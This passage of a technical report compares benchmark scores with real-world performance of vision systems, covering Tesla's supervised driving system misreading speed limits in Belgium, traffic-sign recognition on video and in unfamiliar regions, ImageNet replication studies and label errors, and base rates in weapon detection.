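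The 74.3 percent result from the road tests and the 99.71 percent record on the German recognition benchmark measure different tasks, so the difference between them does not reflect road conditions alone. The benchmark tests only reading the sign. The road tests also cover finding the sign, deciding whether it applies, and remembering it until another limit replaces it. A system could therefore show the wrong limit even if its classifier had perfect precision and recall on individual signs.

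Some of these errors are also unavoidable for a program that sees only the current image. Two streets may look identical even though only one is in a 30 zone, whose entrance sign the car passed a kilometre earlier. A program that gives the same answer for the same image must get one of the streets wrong. That mistake is part of the Bayes error for such a program, but a car can avoid it by remembering the earlier sign or consulting an accurate map. Errors of applying therefore don't show that perfect recognition is impossible, only that the car needs information from outside the image, which can also be wrong.

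### Tesla's system on Belgian roads

The clearest example of an error of applying comes from a test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver keeps watch. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after a process that included over 1,000 of its own test runs, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Belgian authorities then approved it after using the Dutch test data and running a shortened test to assess differences in roads and traffic rules, according to Belga's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*.

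Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised self-driving system over three days in July (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. Its screen showed that it had recognised the roadside 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

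Despite the headline, the car had often read the sign correctly. Johanna.be could not inspect Tesla's software, so the cause of the error is uncertain. The software may have used a mapped limit of 50 km/h for those streets instead of the limit on the sign. Or it may have stopped applying the sign's limit too early, because the sign at the entrance to a 30 zone covers every street until another sign marks the end. A better camera alone would not correct either error.

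The car's speed is weaker evidence of which limit the system identified than its display is. At the time, drivers could set a margin that let the system exceed the limit by up to 50 percent, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. An average of 44 km/h could therefore have come from the margin, from the system wrongly identifying the limit as 50, or from both. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asks EU countries to reject two of the system's speed-related functions. This objection is to deliberate speeding, which would remain a problem even if the system identified every limit correctly.

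Johanna.be looked for failures in places where they mattered to the group, so its test doesn't provide an error rate to compare with Thatcham's. The group reported some good behaviour, including that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. But it also found that the car "often" displayed the wrong limit in 30 km/h zones, which is serious even without a percentage because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h.

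RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that it would have to evaluate all the relevant information thoroughly before drawing conclusions. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, called it "a learning system" that adapts over time and said the driver remains fully responsible. Later versions may well make fewer errors, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the display was misleading the drivers who were supposed to supervise the system.

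Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Earlier in September it had released its own study, concluding that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Both this conclusion and Johanna.be's findings could be true, since other drivers may also do 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A comparison with traffic doesn't measure how often the car identifies the correct limit.

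The speed margin became an issue when Tesla sought approval for the whole EU. The German transport minister announced an agreement in early October to cap it at 10 percent, and RDW approved the change on 3 November, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports. The margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. The cap reduces deliberate speeding but does not correct a mistaken limit, because the margin applies to the limit that the system has recognised, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. If the system mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 10 percent margin allows 55 km/h.

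EU countries met on 6 October without voting on Tesla's assisted-driving system, although Tesla had said they might. The draft agenda had listed only a 25-minute discussion, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. The next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December, Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026) reports. By then nearly a dozen countries, including Italy, had followed the Netherlands in approving the system. Approval across the EU needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. Mannes's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* reports that the draft agenda for 15 December is the first to mention a "possible vote".

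## Sign recognition on video, in other countries and on altered signs

The road tests in Europe could not distinguish failures to read a sign from failures to work out which limit applied. Tests on recorded images measure sign reading alone, because the program only has to find and name the signs. Scores in these tests fall when researchers switch from selected photographs to continuous video, or to regions and types of sign with few training images. The effect on drivers depends largely on whether the errors are spread over many signs or concentrated on a few.

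### From selected images to continuous video

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured the effect of video fairly directly. They used an existing benchmark of Indian night-time signs, which consists of still images taken from road recordings. They went back to the recordings, added a new one, and labelled every visible sign in all 50,732 frames. Then they compared three leading models' scores on the still images with their scores on video of busy city traffic.

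| Model | mAP, images | mAP, video | Accuracy, images | Accuracy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0 | 60.5 | 83.9% | 63.0% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8 | 70.5 | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| LENS-Net | 94.5 | 65.7 | 88.4% | 68.6% |

For the mAP scores, a detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps the annotator's by at least 50 percent. Accuracy is the share of labelled signs that the model both located and named correctly, with a sign counted again in every frame where it appears.

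The images and the video came from the same camera and the same roads. According to Mishra and colleagues, the main difference is that the benchmark excludes frames with severe glare or motion blur, which a car also has to deal with.

We can roughly check this explanation against the accuracy figures. Suppose a model does as well on the ordinary video frames as on the benchmark, but gets every sign wrong in the frames that the benchmark's makers would have discarded. Those frames would have to contain 19 percent of the labelled signs to explain YOLO-TS's drop in accuracy, and 25 percent to explain YOLO-LLTS's. That is possible on a city street at night, but the team did not score the bad frames separately. Other differences may have contributed. The city recording has up to 11 signs in one frame, and people choosing still images may have preferred signs that were close and easy to see.

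The video scores may also be too high. The training images came from the same recordings, so they probably showed some of the signs in the test. The models could do worse on roads that weren't in the recordings.

The top-scoring model also differed between tests. LENS-Net had the highest mAP on images but fell behind YOLO-TS on video. It was also too slow on the small computer the team used, taking more than two seconds per frame.

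### Combining frames

Mishra and colleagues built their own system, Edge-TSR, to use the many views a car gets of each sign. One network detects signs in every third frame, a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same sign, and a second network classifies the sign in each box. The system stores the last five labels it gave the sign. If at least three of them match, with an average confidence above 60 percent, it locks that label. It then changes the label only if another one appears at least three times in the last five, with an average confidence more than five points higher.

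This memory raised Edge-TSR's accuracy on the labelled signs in the city recording from 64.8 to 75.3 percent. Voting without locking gave only 65.2 percent, and locking the first confident answer without a vote gave 62.6 percent, because the system often locked in a mistake.

The tiny improvement from voting alone suggests that the errors were not independent. If a program reads 64.8 percent of frames correctly and its errors are independent, at least three of five readings will be correct about 76 percent of the time. Voting should then have added about 11 points, but it added less than half a point. The program must often have repeated the same mistake in several frames or failed to find the sign at all, and voting on names cannot correct a missed sign. Locking can help with a run of mistakes by keeping an earlier correct reading.

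Memory did not improve every system. When the team added its tracking, voting and filtering rules to YOLO-TS, precision rose from 58.6 to 67.5 percent but recall fell from 66.9 to 58.0 percent. The tracker held back detections it had not yet confirmed, and a rule for removing small advertisements changed 13 percent of the boxes to "unknown".

A system that waits for three readings also needs time. At 71 km/h, the top speed in the team's 55-minute trial drive, the car moved about four metres between readings. That allows plenty of readings of a sign visible for two or three seconds, but perhaps too few of one beside a motorway exit. The team measured speed and temperature on this drive, but not accuracy.

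### Rain, darkness and unfamiliar signs

The team also tested Edge-TSR on three other recordings. Precision and recall here are averages in which every class of sign counts equally.

| Recording | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city at night | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 54.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Unlit country road | 68.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Unfamiliar signs | 24.0% | 28.3% | 37.1% |

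Rain mainly reduced precision. In one frame, the detector put a box around a brake light that water on the lens had blurred into a red disc. On the unlit road, the larger problem was recall, because the detector missed many signs. Each condition has only one recording, so some of these differences may be due to the particular roads.

In the recording of unfamiliar signs, some signs belonged to known categories but had unusual shapes, materials or lettering, and others belonged to categories outside the program's list of 41. The detector still found many of them, with an mAP of 59.4 compared with 73.1 in the city, but the classifier usually mislabeled them. It classified a decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89 percent confidence, well above the level needed for locking, so the system's memory would preserve the mistake.

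### Frame errors and missed signs

None of these figures is the share of signs that a driver would find missing from the display. A sign that stays in view for 30 frames gives the program 30 chances to read it. Suppose that a car passes 1,000 signs, each visible for 30 frames, and that the program reads 70 percent of the 30,000 views correctly. The car accepts a reading if it appears in more than half of the frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a sign is

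$$\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{30}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{30-k}\approx 0.017,$$

or about 17 signs in 1,000. But the same 70 percent can produce very different results.

| Where the errors occur | Signs missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At random in all frames | 17 |
| In every frame of 100 signs, and at random on the rest | 101 |
| In every frame of 300 signs, and nowhere else | 300 |
| In the first nine frames of each sign, while it is far away | 0 |

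Real errors are probably a mixture of these. The failure of simple voting in Edge-TSR suggests that many errors persist for several frames. But distance is a common cause of errors, and it shrinks as the car approaches. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019), the best detector had an average precision of 74.0 on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 93.7 on signs larger than 96 by 96. In the 2014 test on American roads, a tracker made up for nearly all the missed views of stop signs.

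The 20-to-30-point drop that Mishra and colleagues found could therefore mean many missed signs or very few. The 53,231 views they labelled in the city recording may also come from only about 600 to 900 signs, if each was visible for 60 to 90 frames.

### Signs from other regions

The test on Polish signs was one of ten that Zhao and colleagues ran on TS-1M with some of the training images held out. In nine, they removed one country's dataset and all other images from its region. In the tenth, they removed the worldwide Mapillary dataset.

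| Signs held out of training | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| China | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Mapillary (worldwide) | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 89.0% | 93.5% |

CLIP scored highest of 19 models in nine of the ten tests. The exception was Germany, where another model scored highest, at 95.0 percent. Its error rate was about 17 times that of the German recognition benchmark's record holder, which had trained on German signs. The models of Zhao and colleagues also had to learn 454 categories, while the benchmark has 43.

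CLIP's advantage may not come entirely from generalising better. The model may well have seen Polish or Slovenian signs before the test, because its developers had already trained it on a huge number of captioned images and the researchers removed regions only from the later training on signs.

The average on held-out data was 3.6 points lower for ResNet50 and 1.8 points lower for CLIP than on the main TS-1M test, where the training data included every region. This is only a rough measure of the effect of region, because the test images are different and the main test may be too easy. The team divided TS-1M by photograph, so photographs of the same physical sign could end up in both the training and test sets. The Bochum team suspected the same weakness in the old Spanish test. Such overlap could affect many images, since the German benchmark has 30 pictures of each sign and, according to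 Ertler and colleagues, the 104,358 sign images in a Russian dataset show only 15,630 signs.

### Rare and distant signs

Both models are less accurate on rare categories, even within a familiar region, though CLIP loses much less accuracy than ResNet50. But ResNet50's average precision was higher on categories with fewer than 40 test images (94.6 percent) than on the whole test (87.2 percent), probably because Zhao and colleagues' rare-sign test contains no common signs. Mistaking a common speed limit sign for a rare warning sign lowers precision on the full test, but that error cannot occur on the rare-sign test. A car would meet mostly common signs, so a model's precision on rare categories could be much lower on the road.

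The researchers also tested crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which are typical of distant signs. ResNet50 scored 87.7 percent and CLIP 93.1 percent. All 19 models did worse on these crops than on the full test, as expected when the digits are only a few pixels wide.

### Vision-language models

CLIP's results came after additional training on traffic signs. Without that training, CLIP classified 6.6 percent of the TS-1M test images correctly when given only the category names. BLIP and LLaVA, two other vision-language models, got 14.3 and 10.6 percent right. Descriptions of where each sign appears and what it means helped a little, but none of the three models reached 18 percent.

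Trained models can also be sensitive to the wording of the categories. In this experiment, CLIP scored 95.5 percent after training on category names alone. When the researchers added the descriptions only at the test stage, its accuracy fell to 67.4 percent on the same images, so the distribution shift was entirely in the text. When they also trained it with the descriptions, its accuracy was 95.8 percent.

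*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general model without training it on signs. A vision-language model described the official drawings of 303 regulatory signs used in Ohio, and the researchers stored the descriptions in a database. To recognise a sign, the model describes it, a search finds the five most similar descriptions, and a language model chooses among them. Adding a new type of sign requires only a new entry in the database, which is an advantage where lists of signs keep changing.

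This method identified 95.6 percent of the clean drawings correctly, but only 82.5 percent of 181 signs filmed from a car. For the filmed signs, the correct answer was among the search's five candidates 96.5 percent of the time, so many of the errors came from choosing between similar signs. The process took about four seconds on average and sometimes more than 30. At 50 km/h, a car travels over 55 metres in four seconds. The researchers consider the method suitable for checking recordings but too slow for use while driving.

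When asked to identify the clean drawings directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of GPT-5 each got fewer than 10 percent right. This probably understates how well the models could recognize the signs. If the answer had to be an official code such as "R2-1", a model could recognize a sign and still give the wrong code. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Signs that a list leaves out

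The Mapillary dataset shows roughly how many signs fall outside a fixed list. Its annotators were asked to box every traffic sign whose shorter side was over 10 pixels, even if they could not name it. They marked 257,543 signs in 52,453 street photographs from around the world.

| Annotators' decision | Signs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of 313 listed classes | 82,724 | 32% |
| Ambiguous | 85,122 | 33% |
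| Direction signs, information signs and similar groups | 44,332 | 17% |
| No matching design, or a design not yet on the list | 45,365 | 18% |

"Ambiguous" means that a person could not classify the sign, for example because it was too small or something was in front of it. For the main classification test, Ertler and colleagues combined everything outside the 313 classes into one category, "other-sign", and left it out of the score. Their best system had an mAP of 83.4 on the remaining classes.

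Leaving these signs out is partly justified, because many ambiguous signs are far away and a car would soon get a better view, and because a speed-limit reader can ignore directions to the next town. But fewer than half of the unambiguous signs belonged to a listed class. A car has to avoid mistaking the rest for speed limits, and a program gets no credit in the score for recognising that a sign is something else.

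The dataset also shows why a perfect detector might not get a perfect score. A second annotator checked about 26,000 signs and found that the first annotators had missed 0.89 percent, mostly very small ones. If a detector found every sign, the ones the annotators missed would count as false alarms, about nine for every 1,000 signs.

### Altered signs and cars that remember

Tests of research models can also make commercial systems look worse than they are. Security researchers have often shown that small physical changes to a sign can make a research model miss it or mistake it for another sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such changes on commercial cars on a large scale. Some changes worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they often failed against others, and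 the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

Part of the reason seems to be that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. Suppose an alteration prevents a program from reading a sign correctly in 95 percent of frames, and the car keeps the first correct reading. If the errors are independent, the chance that the car gets no correct reading in 30 frames, and the alteration succeeds, is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 percent. If the alteration worked equally well from every distance and angle, though, the errors would not be independent and memory would help much less.

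A car that remembers earlier readings can also retain false ones. If it misreads a roadside board as a speed limit sign in 1 percent of frames, and accepts a sign after a single reading, it has a 26 percent chance of accepting a false one over 30 frames. Manufacturers can require several matching readings, as Edge-TSR does, but the car will then miss more of the signs it can read only briefly.

The same reasoning applies to unaltered signs. YOLO-TS got 72.9 percent of the labelled views right on video, but a car that combined the model's readings well could display a much larger share of the signs correctly, because it needs only a few good views of each. A frame-by-frame benchmark can therefore understate a product's performance, just as a benchmark of selected images can overstate it. To find out how often a car misses a sign, testers have to count the signs it passes rather than the video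 frames.

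## ImageNet tested again with new photographs

Traffic-sign programs scored lower on rainy video and in unfamiliar regions, as expected, because those tests changed the conditions. In 2019 a group of researchers repeated the procedure used to create ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, and tried to change only the photographs. The models' scores still fell by more than ten points on average.

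ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched Flickr and other sites for photographs of each one. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the photographs that matched. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook. Most researchers use a 2012 competition version with 1,000 classes and test their models on its 50,000 "validation" photographs. Each photograph has one label, and the usual score is the share of photographs for which the model's first choice matches it. Every error is therefore a miss for the labeled class and a false alarm for the class the model chose.

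### A new test set from the old recipe

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same 50,000 photographs for years, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) with 10,000 new photographs. They searched Flickr again for photographs from about the same period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original task of selecting, from 48 photographs, those that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who selected it is its "selection frequency", a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. For each class, the team chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set, and removed any wrong labels they found.

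| Model | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

PNASNet, the best model on the original photographs, made over 60 percent more errors on the new ones. The increase is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one percentage point.

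Tuning to the test doesn't explain the drop in accuracy well either. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old photographs, the later models should have lost the most. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every score by the same amount, which their experiment couldn't detect. Still, the old test evidently ranked models well, even though it overstated their accuracy on new photographs.

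The team found a better explanation by changing how they chose the photographs. When they took only photographs that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original. When they took the ten most often selected in each class, it was 2.1 points above. All the photographs came from the same pool, and the team had checked the labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across the team's different selections. That is about the difference between the best and worst of the neural networks that came after AlexNet. A model's accuracy on photographs of the same 1,000 things therefore depends on how hard the photographs are, and when a model is in use, nobody removes the hard ones first.

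Recht and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. Average human accuracy did not change significantly, even on the new images that the models most often misclassified.

### How matching made the photographs harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new ImageNet photographs were harder than Recht's team had intended. They explain the problem with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. You flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads each time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but if you flip them again, about half will land tails.

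If seven out of ten workers select a photograph, its true selection frequency might be 60 or 80 percent. Raw search results contain many poor matches, so a score of seven for a new photograph from Flickr is probably too high. A photograph from ImageNet has already passed one round of selection, so the same score is less likely to be too high. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore tends to pair an ImageNet photograph with a new one that is harder to recognise.

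Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in a simplified model. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, the true selection frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}},$$

where $p_{\text{ImageNet}}$ and $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ are the distributions in the two sources, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that set their shape. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the new set is 71 percent like ImageNet and 29 percent like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers it is 91 percent like ImageNet. More workers reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

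The team then showed each photograph in both sets to 40 new workers. Workers selected the original photographs 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent, although Recht's team had measured the new ones as slightly easier. Reweighting the new photographs with these better measurements, so that they matched the originals, cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Further corrections for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Harder photographs therefore accounted for about two thirds of the original fall.

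The correction also weakened one of Recht's reassuring results, that better models lose less accuracy on the new test. Each extra point on the old test now corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09, which is not good evidence for a smaller loss. There was still no sign that later models lose more.

This reply changes the explanation for the errors, but the models still misclassified more of the new photographs, even though most people matched each one to its label. Users who show a system harder pictures than those in its test should expect more errors, whatever made the test easy.

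### Photographs from unusual angles

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately departed from ImageNet by collecting photographs of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. In ordinary photographs, an object tends to appear in similar settings and positions. A teapot is usually upright on a table, for example, so a model can learn to use the table as a clue. Models did 40 to 45 percent worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. People generally have no trouble recognising the objects, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019).

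ObjectNet is only for testing, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ObjectNet's licence forbids fine-tuning models on it. This prevents the kind of tuning that people had suspected on ImageNet. The comparison with ImageNet covers 18,574 photographs in the 113 classes that the two collections share.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) questions the size of the drop because Barbu's team gave the models whole scenes. ImageNet photographs often show one isolated object, while ObjectNet photographs usually show several, so a model might have failed to pick out the intended object rather than failed to recognise it. Traffic-sign detectors and classifiers differ in the same way. To separate the two tasks, the study drew a box around each object and tested models on the isolated objects.

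ObjectNet also isn't a sample of what a camera would see in a typical home, where most chairs are upright, though a home robot would still need to recognise overturned ones. Its scores show how much models depend on familiar views, but they don't give an error rate for everyday use.

### Predicting the new score from the old one

The regular pattern in Recht's results turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For the old and new ImageNet photographs, the accuracies of 219 models lay almost exactly on a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit). For satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984.

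The line is straightest when researchers rescale both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose each model has a skill $s$, each photograph has a difficulty $\tau$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy on that test satisfies

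$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in skill. The rescaled score on a second test with a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is also linear in the same skill, so plotting the two rescaled scores against each other gives a straight line.

The rescaling greatly changes the new score one would expect from a nearly perfect model. Recht's team fitted a line to the ordinary percentages (new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2). The table compares that line with a rescaled line drawn through the scores of AlexNet and PNASNet.

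| Score on old photographs | New score, ordinary line | New score, rescaled line |
|---|---|---|
| 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| 95% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| 99% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| 99.9% | 90.7% | 99.5% |

On the ordinary line, even a model with a perfect old score would get 9 percent of the new photographs wrong. On the rescaled line, which fits the data better, the gap between the old and new scores closes as the old score approaches 100 percent, but the ratio of new errors to old errors rises. A model that scored 99.9 percent on the old photographs would make four to five times as many errors on the new ones. None of the models in the 2019 experiment scored above 83 percent, so both columns are guesses beyond that point.

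Miller's team also varied the models' size, training time and number of training images. These changes moved models along the line but not above it. Models trained on 1 to 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images all fell on the same line as those trained on the full set. More data of the same kind improved both scores, but the score on unfamiliar images rose only as much as the line predicted.

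Training on different data sometimes helped. Models trained first on ImageNet followed a different line on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may have helped, since each wildlife camera has a fixed view. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, training first on ImageNet raised both scores but left the models on the usual line. CLIP, which was not trained on CIFAR-10, scored slightly above that dataset's line. These models are small by today's standards, but the results suggest that the variety of the training data matters as well as the amount.

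The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data can also break down completely. One test measured how well models detected tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue, including images from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent, so the familiar score was useless for choosing between them.

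When Miller's team added independent noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, the relation between accuracy on the original and noisy images was also weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ was 0.93. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the data can reverse the relation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

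### When the answers are wrong

Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag photographs whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and it flagged 5,440 of the 50,000. They showed each of these to five Mechanical Turk workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three supported it. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8 percent of the 50,000 labels. For about half of the errors, a majority of the workers agreed on another label. There were probably more errors, since people checked only the flagged photographs.

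The researchers found errors in all ten datasets they examined, from 0.15 percent of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. Larger models were better at reproducing the wrong labels. On ImageNet's mislabelled photographs, the large NASNet scored higher than the small ResNet-18 against the original labels, but lower against the corrected ones. The mistakes are systematic, so a powerful model can learn them in training and score higher by repeating them in the test.

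Other photographs have more than one correct answer. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph showing a suspension bridge and a mountain. Both are ImageNet classes, but the original label is "suspension bridge", so a model that answers "mountain" is marked wrong. EVA-02, one of the most accurate models on ImageNet, answered "pier", which is wrong under either label. The original procedure made such cases likely because it asked workers whether a photograph contained an object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) identifies this shortcut as one source of the labelling problems.

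Several teams have relabelled the photographs. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that recent models had improved much less on their new labels than on the old ones. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake that a few top models still made on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per photograph. The best models scored over 97 percent on this version. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were actually correct, but 40 percent were obviously wrong to the human reviewers, so better labels would not have given these models a perfect score.

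The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who labelled the objects in all 50,000 photographs with help from several models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took research to identify. The team traced a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, a similar-looking species.

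Of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one of the classes, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so a model that was always right would score at most 91.4 percent on the old labels. It would score less if it sometimes named a correct object other than the labelled one. EVA-02 scores 91.3 percent, almost the same, but its results on the two sets of labels imply that it gave the wrong original label for at least about 1,370 of the mislabelled photographs. Without those matches, it would have scored below 89 percent.

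A fairer test uses only the 28,685 photographs that have a single valid label and on which the old and new annotators agree. EVA-02 gets 96.9 percent of these right, which leaves nearly 900 errors. Wrong labels therefore explain a large part of the errors on ImageNet, but not all.

The new labels aren't final either. The annotators weren't experts on wildlife, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checking was still under way when the team published. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators rechecked difficult photographs where the answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed from their new labels. They adopted or added the model's answer in about half of these cases.

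Some of the photographs that Recht's team collected are also mislabelled. To estimate how many, Volkov's team took the photographs on which two very different models gave the same answer and counted how often that answer conflicted with the label. It did so for 11.2 percent of them, compared with 4.7 percent for the relabelled ImageNet photographs. They conclude that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong. This assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets. If the new photographs are harder, as Engstrom's team found, the models may give the same wrong answer more often, and fewer than 436 labels could be wrong.

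### Vision-language models on the corrected labels

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, gain the most from corrected labels. Volkov's team used the 48,114 photographs to compare several of these models with more specialised ones, including SigLIP2, which matches images to text as CLIP does, and EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | One valid label, annotators agree |
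|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% |
| SigLIP2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |

The corrected labels reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from about 19 points to 14. This is still a large lead, though GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. In the earlier study of 625 classes, which left out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o fell from 13.7 points to 7.7. The two studies used different classes and scoring rules, so the scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4o.

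The way researchers ask the question also affects the results. Kisel and colleagues first gave Qwen3-VL a list of all 1,000 classes and counted any answer outside the list as wrong. It scored 71.4 percent on the new labels. Matching each stray answer to the closest name on the list raised the score to 74.4 percent, so a low score can reflect a mismatch in names. When they let the model answer freely and then found the closest class, it scored 76.7 percent. Multiple-choice tests with four options gave higher scores still, because the model had to rule out only three wrong answers, which can be easy.

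Volkov's team also looked at toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects, which are uncommon in photographs and belong to the long tail. EfficientNetV2, a conventional image network, scored 9.8 points lower on these than on single-label photographs overall. EVA-02 scored 4.2 points lower and GPT-5.4 only 2.3 points lower. But there were only 410 such photographs, so GPT-5.4's score has a margin of error of about four points and its drop could be due to chance. EVA-02 also recognised more of them than GPT-5.4, 87.3 percent compared with 75.6 percent.

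A model can therefore lose less accuracy on unusual images and still make more errors overall. Broad training seems to make models less dependent on having seen many examples of a particular thing, as CLIP's results on rare traffic signs also suggested. But the general-purpose models in these tests were still less accurate on ImageNet's classes than a model that learned those classes directly.

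## Weapon detection in schools and on public transport

ImageNet has 50 test photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so goldfish are as common in the test as suspension bridges. In a school, however, almost everyone a gun-detection program checks is unarmed. This alone can make most of its alarms false, even if it distinguishes guns from other objects as well as it did in testing.

### One gun in 100,000 people

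Suppose a detector with 99 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent screens a million people, 10 of whom are carrying guns. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1 percent. Finding all 10 guns would barely raise its precision, because false alarms would still outnumber true ones by about 100 to 1.

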